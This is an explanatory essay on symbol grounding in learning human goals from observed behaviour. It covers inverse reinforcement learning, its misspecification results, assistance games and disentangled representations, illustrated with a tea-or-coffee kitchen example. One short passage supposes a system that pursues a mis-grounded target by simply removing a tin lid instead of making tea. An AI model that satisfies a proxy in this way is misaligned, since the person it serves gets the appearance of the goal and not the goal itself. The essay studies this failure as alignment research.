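# Symbol grounding in learning human goals from observed behaviour

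## What is symbol grounding, and why does learning goals from behaviour need it?

Symbol grounding is the task of establishing which thing in the world a symbol stands for, well enough to use it for that thing. The word "horse" stands for horses, and English speakers can pick out a horse when they see one. A line of text in a script that nobody can read has lost this connection, even though its characters are still in the same order. Philosophers and cognitive scientists took up the problem in the 1980s while arguing over whether a computer could mean anything by the symbols it processes. The problem has since returned in a more practical form in research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

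Some alignment proposals would have a machine infer what people want from their behaviour and act on the result, because people find it hard to write their goals down completely and their behaviour can be recorded. But a machine that learned about the world from raw video contains only unlabelled internal variables. These variables, or patterns of activation across many of them, are the machine's symbols. Before the machine can infer a person's goals from the video, someone or some procedure has to determine which symbols represent that person, which represent their actions, and which represent the things they care about.

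### A dictionary with no way out

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad gave the best-known statement of the problem in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990). He criticised the theory that thinking consists of manipulating symbols by explicit rules. Such rules operate only on the shapes of the symbols. An outsider can interpret the whole system as being about horses or chess, but that interpretation is supplied by the outsider and is not part of the system.

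To show what is missing, Harnad imagines someone who has to learn Chinese from only a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. The learner looks up a word, finds a string of other Chinese words, and looks those up in turn, without ever reaching a meaning. If Chinese is to be the learner's second language, the task is very difficult but possible. Cryptologists have done something similar with ancient scripts, but they had a first language, knowledge of the world, word-frequency statistics, and guesses about what people of the time were likely to write about. If Chinese is to be the learner's first language, Harnad thinks the task is impossible, even with access to all of Chinese literature.

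Harnad's own solution ties some of the symbols to the senses. A system first needs copies of what its sensors receive, which are enough to tell whether two inputs look alike. It then needs detectors for the features that separate horses from mules and everything else. Harnad suggests that a neural network could learn these from examples, with feedback on the names. Once the system has detectors for "horse" and "stripes", "zebra" can be defined as a horse with stripes, and someone who had never seen a zebra could recognise one from that definition.

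A learner can work out all the words in a dictionary from their definitions only if it already knows some of them from another source. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (Blondin Massé, Chicoisne and colleagues, 2008) proves that a set of known words is enough exactly when it contains at least one word from every circle of definitions. The paper illustrates this with a toy dictionary of 15 words, in which, for example, *apple* is "red fruit", *fruit* is "eatable thing", *eatable* is "good", *good* is "not bad" and *bad* is "not good". Three words (*not*, *or* and *thing*) are defined only as themselves, and two pairs (*good* and *bad*, *dark* and *light*) define each other. These make five separate circles, so the learner must start with at least five words. A learner who knows only *bad*, *light*, *not* and *thing* can work out *dark* and *good*, then *eatable*, then *fruit*,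 but can't go further because *color* is "dark or light" and the learner doesn't know *or*. If the learner also knows *or*, it can work out all the remaining words.

Roughly one word in seventy is enough to define the rest of a real dictionary. Vincent-Lamarre, Blondin Massé and colleagues (2014), in *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries*, kept only the most common meaning of each word and computed the smallest set of words from which all the others could be defined. This set had 373 of the 25,132 words in the Cambridge International Dictionary of English and 452 of the 31,026 in the Longman dictionary. For the larger Merriam-Webster and WordNet, several days of computing gave nearly optimal sets of 1,396 out of 91,388 words and 1,094 out of 85,195. An actual learner would probably need more, because the calculation ignores the order of words in a definition and assumes that the learner can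 put them together.

### Two problems under one name

Much of the literature on grounding concerns what gives a symbol its meaning. In 1980, the philosopher John Searle imagined a man in a closed room who answers questions in Chinese by following rules about the shapes of the characters, without understanding any of it. Harnad concluded that the meanings in such a system are "parasitic" on the meanings in our heads. His remedy, connecting symbols to sensory representations, has drawn a similar objection. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) separate five senses of "grounding" and argue that the central one is referential grounding, the relation that ties a representation to a thing in the world. They point out that connecting the word "horse" to a sensory image connects one representation to another and doesn't explain how the image came to be about horses.

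Philosophers have not settled the matter, and they now also disagree about language models, which learn from text. Coelho Mollo and Millière think some of these models can have grounded internal states. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) holds that the models get around the problem and at best inherit whatever grounding human language already has. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) holds that any grounding lies in the traces that people leave in the relations between words when they talk about things.

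A designer who wants to use a trained system needs to know which variable in it stands for a given thing in the world, such as a cup of tea, and whether a program can use that variable. These questions can be answered while the philosophical one stays open. An engineer building a thermostat needs a voltage that rises and falls with the temperature of the room, but doesn't need a theory of what the voltage means. Harnad says in a note that grounding is strictly a problem for models of the mind. If ungrounded symbols do everything that AI requires, he sees no reason to demand that they have intrinsic meaning, though he suspects that robotics and machine vision would gain from grounding.

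Müller (2015), in *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?*, similarly distinguishes a "hard" problem from an "easy" one. The hard problem is how physics gives rise to meaning, which he thinks involves the problem of consciousness. The easy problem is how to explain and reproduce, in a machine, what meaning does for behaviour. The designer's question is close to the easy problem, but answering it also requires knowing which of the machine's variables represent which things. A robot might handle teacups without error while its makers had no idea which of its variables represented the cup, and then they could not write a goal that mentions cups.

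Müller also argues that symbols presuppose some goal, since without one nothing counts as using a symbol rightly or wrongly. A philosopher then has to explain the goal too, but a designer can take the standard from the system's purpose. A variable is good enough if it tracks the cup in the situations where the system will rely on it.

### What a short key is worth

An example from the AI alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong shows how much can depend on the designer's question. In it, someone has written a detailed encyclopaedia of the world in Linear A, a script of Minoan Crete that no one today can read. A short text also survives in both Linear A and English, much as the Rosetta Stone carries one decree in Egyptian and Greek. The encyclopaedia is nearly useless on its own, but the bilingual text, though tiny by comparison, lets an English reader understand all of it.

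The key adds hardly any information in the technical sense. In information theory, the entropy of a text is roughly the number of bits needed to record it, and the encyclopaedia has the same entropy whether or not anyone can read it. The key restores the connection between the text and the world. Armstrong compares the encyclopaedia with a random string of characters of equal entropy. A key could turn the random string into true statements about the world, but it would have to be huge, because it would have to contain all the statements already. A short key works for the encyclopaedia only because its author and its reader learned their terms from the same world.

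If a machine's learned model is like the encyclopaedia, a few reliable links between its variables and human concepts could make much of it usable. It is unclear how similar the two are, because a network trained on pixels may divide a scene into different categories from those of the encyclopaedia's human author, who presumably had words for rabbits and meals.

Even before finding a key, a reader can get some evidence about what the words mean from the text itself. Suppose the reader suspects that one word in the encyclopaedia means either "rabbit" or "cooked meal", and that another means "fur". "Rabbit" is the better guess if the text implies that fur is nearly always present where the first word applies, and "cooked meal" is better if fur is nearly always absent. This is the cryptologist's method again, and it depends on the reader already having the concepts of rabbits, meals and fur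 to try as meanings.

The same example shows why a translation can fit all the evidence so far and still be wrong. An author who has seen only white rabbits may use a word that means "white rabbit", or a word that means "rabbit" while believing that all rabbits are white. The author would make the same statements in both cases until a brown rabbit appeared.

Armstrong therefore treats grounding as an empirical matter that admits of degrees. He begins with a perfect case. Let *f* be a symbol in another agent's model, as an observer interprets it, and let *g* be one of the observer's own concepts. The symbol counts as perfectly grounded for that observer if

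P(*f* = *n* | *h*) = P(*g* = *n* | *h*)

for every value *n* and every possible history *h* of what the observer has seen. Hardly any symbol could pass. If *f* is somebody else's count of the people in a room, the observer should trust it when that other person is in the room and the observer is outside, and should stop trusting it when they change places. A lifelike robot in bad light might mislead even the person inside. The useful thing to find out is what a symbol tracks and under which conditions.

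### What the machine has learned, and what a goal is

A world model is the part of a system that predicts what the system will observe, including what will follow from an action. One way to build one is to train a neural network, a program whose output depends on a very large number of adjustable weights, to predict video. The weights start at random values. The network receives video and predicts the next frame, and a training procedure compares the prediction with the actual frame and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The predictions are noise at first, but after enough repetitions they may be good enough to show water coming out of a kettle when it tilts.

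Steven Byrnes, who studies how to make brain-like AI safe, calls such processes "learning from scratch". In *"Learning from scratch" in the brain*, last revised in 2026, he warns against confusing this with a blank slate. The designer supplies no concept of a kettle, but still chooses the learning algorithm, the layout of the network and settings such as the speed of learning, and these choices make some patterns easier to learn than others.

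Predicting what happens next in a video often requires information that the current frame doesn't show. For example, the water in a closed kettle may be hot or cold, and a model can estimate its temperature from the fact that someone pressed the switch three minutes ago. A quantity that a model infers to explain its observations, but doesn't observe directly, is called a latent variable. A person's intention to make tea would also be one if the model has formed a variable for it, but that is hard to tell by inspecting the model. Byrnes, writing about the brain in *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, pictures the contents of a learned model as a huge number of unlabelled entries like "pattern 387294 implies pattern 579823 with confidence 0.184".

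A reward function represents an agent's goals by assigning a number to each state of the world, or to each outcome, with higher numbers for those the agent favours more. For a person who likes tea best, a cup of tea might score 1, a cup of coffee 0.4 and an empty cup 0. Given a reward function and a world model, a planning program can search for actions that lead to a high score. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead starts with a record of an agent's states and actions and searches for a reward function under which those actions make sense, often using a formula for the probability of each action under each candidate function.

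In a board game, the positions and moves are defined in advance, so a researcher can write down the record of states and actions directly. A video of a kitchen contains only pixels, so the states and actions have to be identified first.

### The genome and the programmer

Byrnes observed in 2019 that evolution has already faced this difficulty. Both a genome and an AI programmer must specify, before learning begins, something that will steer behaviour through concepts that exist only after learning and take a different form in every individual. His example was a child who gets one cookie, sees that Alice got two, and feels that this is unfair. In the learned part of the child's brain, the fact about the cookies is an arbitrary pattern of firing neurons. The inborn circuits that produce indignation contain nothing about cookies, yet the pattern somehow activates them.

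In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, last revised in 2025, Byrnes argues that the genome could not have specified which neurons to wire to the circuit, because those neurons came to stand for Alice and cookies during the child's own life. Learning the connection would require a signal that distinguishes correct from incorrect, and computing that signal is the original problem again. The problem is no easier for a programmer. In Byrnes's example of an AI meant to cure Alzheimer's disease, the concept of a cure would lie somewhere inside a large structure that the AI had learned for itself, and code written beforehand cannot refer to it in any straightforward way.

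The comparison gives some reason for hope, since people come to care about fairness and about one another, and if Byrnes is right about the brain, some mechanism makes the connection. The comparison rests on his hypothesis that more than 90 per cent of the human brain learns from scratch, and he is not sure whether other researchers would call that view mainstream. He also grants that a critic could take the puzzle as a reason to reject the hypothesis. The two positions also differ. A programmer can inspect a trained network, test it and label its parts, which the genome cannot do, but evolution had an immense number of generations to try out designs.

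### Tea or coffee

An overhead camera in a kitchen records a person making a hot drink each morning, usually tea but occasionally coffee. A machine is supposed to work out from the video what the person likes and, eventually, have the right drink ready. This takes four steps.

| Step | In the kitchen | Is it a grounding step? |
|---|---|---|
| Form variables from pixels | The model learns patterns that help to predict the next frame, perhaps one for the kettle and one for the shape that moves about beside it | No. It produces the symbols |
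| Find the person and the actions | A procedure picks out the variables that stand for the person, and separates what the person does (reaching for the tea) from what merely happens (steam rising) | Yes |
| Infer the goal | IRL or a similar method concludes from the choices that this person prefers tea | No, but it works on grounded variables |
| Express the goal in the machine's own variables and act on it | The system sets "this person has a cup of tea" as its target, in whatever form its model has for that, and plans towards it | Yes |

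Mistakes of inference and mistakes of grounding can look the same to an observer. Suppose a person drinks no coffee for a week because the tin is empty, and the program infers that they no longer like it. Every variable in the program may stand for exactly what the designer thinks it does. The mistake is one of inference, because the program treated not drinking coffee as a choice when the person had none to drink, and a better theory of choice would correct it.

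Suppose the person always comes down in a blue dressing gown, and the variable chosen for "the person" actually tracks the gown. On most mornings, no error is apparent. But when a guest borrows the gown, the guest's coffee is recorded as the person's, and no improvement to the theory of choice will correct that. IRL will still produce a reward function, because it uses whatever variables it is given.

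Even after inferring the goal perfectly, a system can express it wrongly. In the video, a red tin is open on the counter every morning the person has tea, so a variable for the open tin fits the recordings as well as a variable for tea in the cup. This is the same ambiguity as in the white rabbit example, except that the system will now act on its interpretation. If its target is the open tin, it can reach that target by taking off the lid, without making any tea.

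## What do methods that infer goals from behaviour take for granted?

In most IRL research, the program receives its record of states and actions as a list, so nobody has to extract it from video. This research is still relevant to the kitchen, because much of it is about how far a program's conclusions go wrong when some of its assumptions are false. Failing to identify the person or their actions makes some of those assumptions false.

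### What the designer supplies

IRL usually describes the agent's surroundings as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and a transition function. The transition function gives the probability of each possible next state after a given action in a given state. In the kitchen, a state might consist of what is in the cup, the kettle and the two tins, and the actions might be making tea and making coffee. A discount rate between 0 and 1 sets the fraction of its value that a reward keeps for each step the agent has to wait. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, so it fully describes the agent's behaviour.

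To get from behaviour to a reward function, the program also needs a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how people act given what they want. A common choice is Boltzmann rationality, under which people usually pick the better option but sometimes slip:

P(*action*) ∝ exp(*β* × *value*)

The value of an action is the total discounted reward the person can expect if they take it and choose well afterwards. The number *β* measures how reliably they pick the better option. At *β* = 0 they choose at random, and at a high *β* they almost never choose the worse one. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the program gets a probability by dividing the right-hand side by its sum over all the options.

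The program uses this formula to calculate how probable each recorded action would be if a given reward function were the true one. It multiplies these probabilities together, then multiplies the result by how plausible that reward function was beforehand, and favours the functions with the highest scores.

The designer normally specifies the states, actions and transition function in advance. The designer also decides which options the person had, because the sum in the formula runs over them. Suppose someone has no preference between tea and coffee, but the coffee tin is empty on half of the mornings. They will drink tea 75% of the time. A program that assumes both drinks were always available, and uses *β* = 2, will infer that tea is worth 0.55 more to them than coffee. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, classified errors about the available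 options and found that some do much more harm than others. In the most extreme case, the person's choice is the worst, by their true reward function, of the options the robot assumes they had, and the robot infers that they want nearly the opposite of what they do want.

### What misread actions do to the answer

Suppose tea is worth exactly 1 more than coffee to the person in the kitchen, *β* is 2, and both drinks are always available. If coffee has value 0 and tea has value 1, the probability of tea is

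exp(2) / (exp(2) + exp(0)) = 7.39 / 8.39 = 0.88

so the person makes tea on 88% of mornings. IRL runs the same formula backwards. If tea appears in a share *p* of the record, the inferred difference in value is

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) / *β*

which recovers the correct difference of 1 when *p* is 0.88.

Now suppose a procedure labels each morning's video "tea" or "coffee", and gets 30% of the mornings wrong at random, whichever drink the person made. The record then shows tea on 65% of mornings (0.7 × 88% + 0.3 × 12%), and the inferred difference shrinks from 1 to 0.31. The program still infers that the person prefers tea, so it will choose correctly if it only has to choose between the two drinks. But suppose the milk for tea has run out, and fetching more has a disutility of 0.5 for the person on the same scale. The trip is worth making if tea is worth 1 more than coffee, but not if the difference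 is 0.31.

Errors that run in one direction can do more damage. The labelling procedure may have learned from videos in which only coffee drinkers used tall mugs, while this person makes half of their tea in one. If it labels half of the tea-making as coffee-making and labels all the coffee-making correctly, the labels show tea on 44% of mornings and the inferred difference is −0.12, a slight preference for coffee. With these numbers, the inferred preference reverses once the procedure mislabels more than about 43% of the tea-making.

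Recording more mornings would only make the program more confident in the wrong number. Knowing the error rate would help, because a designer who knew that the procedure missed half of the tea could double 44% to get 88%. But measuring the error rate requires knowing what the person really made on a sample of mornings, and that sample would serve the same purpose as the short bilingual text in Armstrong's example.

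The record alone doesn't show the problem. A person who really values tea only 0.31 more than coffee would also produce a record with 65% tea. A household would produce the same percentage if a guest with exactly the opposite taste wore the blue dressing gown on 30% of mornings.

### Recognising an action

In an essay on the pitfalls of IRL, Steinhardt and Evans identified the recognition of human actions as a source of misspecification, a mismatch between what an inference method assumes and the process that produced the data. They write that IRL is appealing partly because any record of human behaviour could serve as data, including YouTube videos and history books. But IRL requires pairs of states and actions, along with a known transition function. When an expert parks a car, a computer can log the car's position and the signals to the steering wheel and brake, and a driving simulator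 can provide the transition function. A video provides none of this. Its frames show only part of the scene, often jump forward in time, and don't separate the state from the action.

One example is a film of two co-pilots flying a plane. A pilot may nudge the controls or nod to the other, and a program could easily miss either action. Then someone attacks one of the pilots, who hits back by reflex. It is debatable whether the blow is evidence of what the pilot values. A designer who uses an off-the-shelf action classifier adopts its makers' answer, and inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) can't correct that answer, because the difference between a choice and a reflex lies in mental processes that the data don't record. A milder case is the person in the kitchen who, half asleep, reaches for the usual tin out of habit.

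Much of this difficulty disappears when people act through a computer, because software can record what was on the screen as the state and each click as the action. Steinhardt and Evans note that this excludes the many people with limited ability to use a computer, and that some preferences, such as preferences about physical activities, are hard to learn from clicks. In the kitchen example, states and actions would also be easy to record if the person ordered each drink by pressing one of two buttons, but the button presses would reveal little about what else the person cares about.

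A program can recognise an action correctly and still infer the wrong goal, because it can't observe a person's beliefs directly and may misjudge what they knew. Someone who walks to a café that has already closed may appear to have wanted a walk, and someone who keeps forgetting a password may appear to want to reset it.

A wrong assumption about how people treat time has a similar effect. Steinhardt and Evans ran IRL on the case of Alice, who has nine days to write a paper and leaves it until the last possible day. A fully rational person would write the paper on the first day or never, so each day of delay counts as evidence that she doesn't care. After six days, a program based on rational choice with random slips gave a very high probability that the paper was worth less to Alice than the effort of writing it. That probability never became high in a program that allowed for her giving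 extra weight to immediate costs.

Checking how well the program predicts behaviour can miss such mistakes. Suppose someone does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A program that infers that they enjoy boring tasks will predict their behaviour correctly 99% of the time, but it will wrongly predict that they carry on with the task after a short cut to the goal opens up.

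### Which errors IRL tolerates

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out mathematically which mismatches are harmless. They assume that the person has a true reward function *R*\*, and that some process *g* turns it into the behaviour the program observes. The program has its own behavioural model, *f*. With unlimited data, it settles on a reward function *R*ₕ that would explain the behaviour if *f* were correct:

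*f*(*R*ₕ) = *g*(*R*\*)

If *f* and *g* differ, *R*ₕ may differ from *R*\*. Skalse and Abate judge the result by two standards. The lenient one requires only that the same policies are best under both reward functions, while the strict one requires that both functions rank all policies in the same order.

By the lenient standard, Boltzmann rationality tolerates any process in which every action has some chance of occurring and the best action in each state is also the most frequent. An error-prone labelling procedure can count as part of *g*, because the program receives only the labels. A procedure that makes random errors on 30% of mornings then meets these conditions, since tea remains the most frequent label, but one that mislabels half of the tea does not.

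By the strict standard, the Boltzmann model tolerates only a wrong value of *β*. Suppose a person whose *β* is 1 makes tea on 73% of mornings. A program that assumes *β* is 2 infers a difference in value of 0.5 instead of 1. The error halves every difference in value but leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. A model that assumes people always act optimally tolerates no misspecification by either standard.

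None of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount rate or transition function, and Skalse and Abate had shown that the same holds for nearly any natural alternative. They presumed then that a small error in either would still lead to a similar reward function, but in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) they found that this isn't guaranteed. They measured the distance between two reward functions from 0, where the functions rank all policies alike, to 1, where they rank them in opposite orders. Almost all pairs of reward functions are about 0.5 apart. However small the error in the discount rate or transition function, inverse reinforcement learning can't guarantee a reward function less than 0.5 from the true one.

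To see how this can happen with the discount rate, suppose the person can either leave for work at once or boil water first and then drink tea. Consider two reward functions:

- Boiling water is worth 0 and drinking tea is worth 1.
- Boiling water is worth 90 and drinking tea is worth −99.

A person with a discount rate of 0.90 values a reward one step away at 90% of its size. Staying is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 under the tea lover's function and 90 − 0.9 × 99 = 0.9 under the strange one, so the person behaves the same way under both. At a discount rate of 0.95, staying is worth 0.95 under the tea lover's function. Under the strange one it is worth 90 − 0.95 × 99 = −4.05, so leaving at once is better. A program that wrongly assumes a rate of 0.95 is given the same behaviour whichever function is true, so it must give the same answer, even though at that rate different actions are best under the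 two functions.

Errors about transitions work in a similar way. Skalse and Abate imagine an agent on a slippery grid. When it tries to move right, it goes straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, with equal probability. One reward function gives 1 for each of these moves. Another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal. Both average 1 for trying to move right. If the leftward moves have the opposite rewards, both average −1 for trying to move left, so the agent behaves the same under either function. A program that models the grid without slipping would treat the two functions as opposites, because the first would then reward moving right and the second would reward moving left.

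The same paper also proves that no behavioural model in which probabilities change smoothly with reward, including the Boltzmann model, can guarantee a good answer when the observed policy is slightly off. For example, suppose a person barely cares which drink they have. If tea is worth 0.01 more than coffee, they make tea on 50.5% of mornings, and if coffee is worth 0.01 more, they make tea on 49.5%. A very small labelling error can turn one record into the other. Excluding reward functions with small numbers doesn't solve this, because a function can contain large numbers that have no effect on behaviour.

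These are worst-case results, so a single pair of reward functions is enough to rule out a guarantee, even if the pair is implausible. Few people would believe that someone gets 90 from boiling water and −99 from drinking tea. If the designer can exclude such functions in advance, the worst case may be less severe. For example, a wrong discount rate does no harm when only one step in the environment carries a reward, because the rate then doesn't affect which policy is best. But the designer has to be sure that the true reward function is among those that remain.

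*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites an empirical study by Chan and colleagues in which wrong behavioural models led to large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrank as the models improved. Skalse and Abate think it will never be realistic to remove all misspecification, except perhaps in very narrow domains.

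All of the theorems assume that the states and actions are fixed and known. A system that learns its world model from video has to learn the transition function too, and will get some of it wrong. The theorems don't establish how small these errors must be for the system to be safe, so it would have to rely on the reward functions in its range being reasonable.

### The same behaviour, with the opposite preference

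Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, removed the problem of the faulty record altogether. In their setting, the machine knows the environment perfectly and can already predict everything the person will do. It still has to divide the person's policy *π* into a reward function *R* and a "planner" *p*, the method, with all its biases, by which the person gets from wanting something to acting:

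*p*(*R*) = *π*

Any reward function can fit any policy if the planner is free to vary. Someone who nearly always makes tea may like tea and choose well, like coffee and consistently choose badly, or care about neither and follow a fixed routine. The Boltzmann formula has a small version of this problem, because behaviour depends only on *β* multiplied by the value. A *β* of 2 with tea worth 1 more than coffee predicts the same choices as a *β* of −2 with tea worth 1 less. IRL avoids the second reading because the designer assumes that *β* is positive.

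Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists often do when faced with this kind of ambiguity, doesn't help here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. Applying the planner to the reward function gives the policy, so the shortest pair can't be much shorter than the policy itself. But some absurd pairs are hardly longer than the policy. One pairs a reward of zero for everything with a planner that ignores the reward function and outputs the policy. Another rewards the person for doing exactly what they do. Reversing the signs of a sensible planner and a sensible reward function also adds almost nothing to the length, so simplicity doesn't even distinguish a preference from its opposite.

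Armstrong and Mindermann don't prove one part of their argument, that the sensible explanation is longer than the absurd ones. They offer it as a conjecture, supported by how much detail a realistic account of human bias would need. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they were willing to pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would have to quantify such effects for each person. The result also depends on the language the programs are written in, although Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it holds for any reasonable language.

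If nothing is known about the planner, then whatever the machine does, some reward function that fits the person's behaviour will give the machine at least half the worst possible loss.

People judge what others want all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share what they call normative assumptions, which are not learned from observation. They hope that a few such assumptions, combined with data, would be enough to infer goals. An example from Steinhardt and Evans shows why some are necessary. Bob has smoked for years and would continue even if an effective treatment for the addiction existed. The theory that he values smoking predicts his behaviour in a very wide range of circumstances, but an observer who knows about addiction might reasonably reject it.

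Perfect grounding would therefore not remove this difficulty. A machine could correctly identify which variable stands for Bob and which for a cigarette without being able to tell whether it should offer him one. Grounding may still be necessary for a solution. Steinhardt and Evans mention the view that people's choices reflect their values better after long thought or expert advice. A program that relied on this view would have to recognise in its data when people were thinking or consulting someone, and both are harder to detect in kitchen camera footage than making tea.

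### Values that people never act on

People also have values that they never have occasion to show. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) writes that he values not having a scorpion in his bedroom, though he has never had to run away from one. The more an AI system can affect, the more such values it needs to learn, including attitudes to catastrophes that have never happened.

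His proposal is to infer values from other values. Much of what people want is a means to something else, so a system that knows the more basic value, and how the person thinks the world works, can work out the rest. He illustrates this with Miriam, who gets a flu vaccination. An IRL program might assign a reward to being vaccinated. It would then have no way to conclude that she wants to avoid the flu, which is why she went. In his formula, the value of an outcome is whatever it is worth in itself, plus the difference it makes to the person's other outcomes:

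*V*(*o*) = *r*(*o*) + Σ *Impact*(*o*, *x*)

Suppose having the flu is worth −10 to Miriam and staying healthy is worth 0, and she believes a vaccine would cut her risk from 20% to 5%. If she gets nothing else from the vaccine, its value to her is 0.15 × 10 = 1.5. That value would drop to 0 if she learned she was already immune, but a program that had assigned 1.5 to vaccination itself would still recommend it. In the kitchen, a program might likewise assign value to a full kettle because the person fills it every morning, and keep filling it after someone has handed the person a cup of tea.

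The proposal would let a system reach many conclusions from few observations, and people do seem to reason about each other in this way. De Font-Reaulx is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, would not want the scorpion either. But the method assumes that people's values fit together in a broadly rational way, and Armstrong and Mindermann say that this kind of assumption about the planner can't be derived from behaviour. The method also needs more grounding than ordinary IRL. The system has to identify a variable for the vaccination, another for the flu, and whatever represents Miriam's belief that the vaccination prevents the flu. Her concept of flu may also cover different illnesses from the machine's.

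### What each method needs grounded

Assistance games, like IRL, are a way to get a machine to do what people want by learning from them. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced them in 2016 under the name cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. A person and a robot work towards the same reward function, but only the person knows it. The robot treats the person's actions as evidence about the function, and its remaining uncertainty can give it a reason to ask a question or accept a correction. The robot therefore has to recognise the person's actions while it is acting. If the person pushes away a cup of coffee and the robot interprets this as making room on the table, it misses the correction. Unlike someone in an old video, the person can notice the mistake and try again more clearly.

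Imitation learning copies a person's policy without using a reward function. It can still face the grounding problem because, as Steinhardt and Evans point out, a program has to recognise actions before it can copy them. It also has to match them to actions of its own. A human driver in the 1930s and a self-driving car have similar tasks, but it would be difficult to convert the driver's policy into one the car could use. If a person demonstrates the task by operating the machine's own controls, the machine can log the commands directly and doesn't need to recognise the actions.

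In learning from human ratings, a common method for training language models, developers ask people to compare two outputs and train a reward function to predict their choices, usually with the same exponential formula as IRL. The software records who gave the rating, what the options were and which one the person chose, so nobody has to identify people or actions in raw data. The system still has to connect the rating to the right feature of what the person saw. If people approve of the kitchen videos that end with a cup of tea, the learned reward function may respond to the open red tin rather than the tea.

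| Method | What has to be grounded | If the system can't find the person or their actions | If it misreads some of the actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRL from video | The person, their actions and options, and the things the reward function mentions | Blocked, because there is no record to learn from | It learns a distorted goal, sometimes a reversed one |
| Assistance game | The same, while the robot is acting | Blocked, unless the person has another channel such as a button | It acts on a distorted goal, but the person may be able to correct it |
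| Imitation from video | The person, their actions, and the machine's equivalent of each action | Blocked | It copies the wrong action some of the time |
| Human ratings | The feature of the output that the person was judging | Hardly affected | Rarely arises, because the software logs the choices |

A missing variable affects the three methods that learn from observed behaviour very differently from an inaccurate one. IRL and imitation from video can't start until someone labels the actions or a program recovers them from unlabelled video, but once they have a record of the actions, they will run on it however poor it is.

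The effect of a poor record then depends on how the system uses it. If the labelling procedure gets 30% of the mornings wrong at random, an imitator makes tea on 65% of mornings. A system that maximises the inferred reward makes tea every morning, which serves the person better. If the procedure instead mislabels half of the tea as coffee, the imitator still makes tea on 44% of mornings, but the maximising system makes coffee every morning. Maximising can therefore hide the effect of a moderate error, but fail completely when the error is slightly larger or more one-sided.

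Ratings avoid the most serious of these failures by having people ground persons and actions through the interface. But somebody has to supply the ratings, and they can rate only what they see. Armstrong and Mindermann's problem also remains, because choosing one output over another is also behaviour. Someone in a hurry may approve whichever answer is shorter, and the system can't distinguish that from a preference for short answers without some assumption about how people rate.

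## Why does a model learned from raw data not say which parts are people and actions?

Training a world model to predict what happens in a kitchen doesn't guarantee that it will have one variable for the hand and another for the kettle. Training only compares predicted frames with actual ones, so two networks that predict the same frames get the same score, even if their variables divide up the scene differently. A model may still learn separate variables for the hand and the kettle, and a designer could then read the person's actions from them without labelled videos.

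### Turning the axes

Suppose a very simple video shows only a hand and a kettle on a counter. Let *H* and *K* be their positions along it, measured from the average position in units of 10 cm. Treat each frame as a separate snapshot, and assume that *H* and *K* are independent and normally distributed with a variance of 1. One network describes each frame by *H* and *K* and draws the picture from those two numbers. Another uses

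*S* = (*H* + *K*) / √2

*D* = (*K* − *H*) / √2

On a graph with *H* on one axis and *K* on the other, this turns the axes by 45 degrees. The second network loses no information, because it can compute *H* = (*S* − *D*) / √2 and *K* = (*S* + *D*) / √2 and then draw the same picture.

Requiring the variables to be independent doesn't rule out *S* and *D*, because they are independent too. Each has a variance of (1 + 1) / 2 = 1. Their covariance, which measures how far they rise and fall together, is (Var *K* − Var *H*) / 2 = 0, and for variables produced by rotating normal ones, zero covariance means independence. The frames form a round cloud on the graph that looks the same from every angle, so any other rotation would also give independent variables.

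But both new variables combine the positions of the hand and the kettle. If the hand moves one unit to the right while the kettle stays put, *S* rises by 0.71 and *D* falls by 0.71. If someone slides the kettle one unit to the right while the hand stays put, both rise by 0.71. A program that treated *S* as the hand's position would record a hand movement every time the kettle moved. More video wouldn't reveal the mistake, because both networks fit every frame equally well.

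*Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2019) uses the same rotation to explain a weakness of variational autoencoders. In a variational autoencoder, one network compresses an image into a few latent variables and another rebuilds the image from them. Successful training shows that the model has the right distribution of images, but it generally doesn't show whether the latent variables are the ones that produced the images.

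### An impossibility theorem

The same problem arises when the cloud isn't round. If the hand and the kettle were equally likely to be anywhere along the counter, the frames would fill a square on the graph. Rotating the square would change how it looks, but other ways of recoding the two positions would leave the distribution unchanged. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved a general version of this in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. Researchers call a representation disentangled if each of its variables responds to only one factor in the scene, such as an object's position or colour. The theorem shows that any two or more independent latent variables with a probability density can be recoded in infinitely many ways so that every new variable depends on every old one, while the new set has exactly the same distribution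 as the old.

To build such a recoding, the proof first converts each variable to its percentile, then converts that percentile to the matching value of a normal distribution. The resulting cloud of points is round, so it can be rotated without changing its shape. After the rotation, the proof reverses the two conversions. For example, a hand 84% of the way along the counter and a kettle at 50% have normal scores of 1 and 0. Rotating by 45 degrees gives 0.71 and −0.71, which convert back to 76% and 24%. If the hand then moves to 98%, both new variables change, to 92% and 8%, though the kettle hasn't moved.

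A method given only the images can't distinguish the original variables from the recoded ones. If its representation is disentangled with respect to one set, it is entangled with respect to the other.

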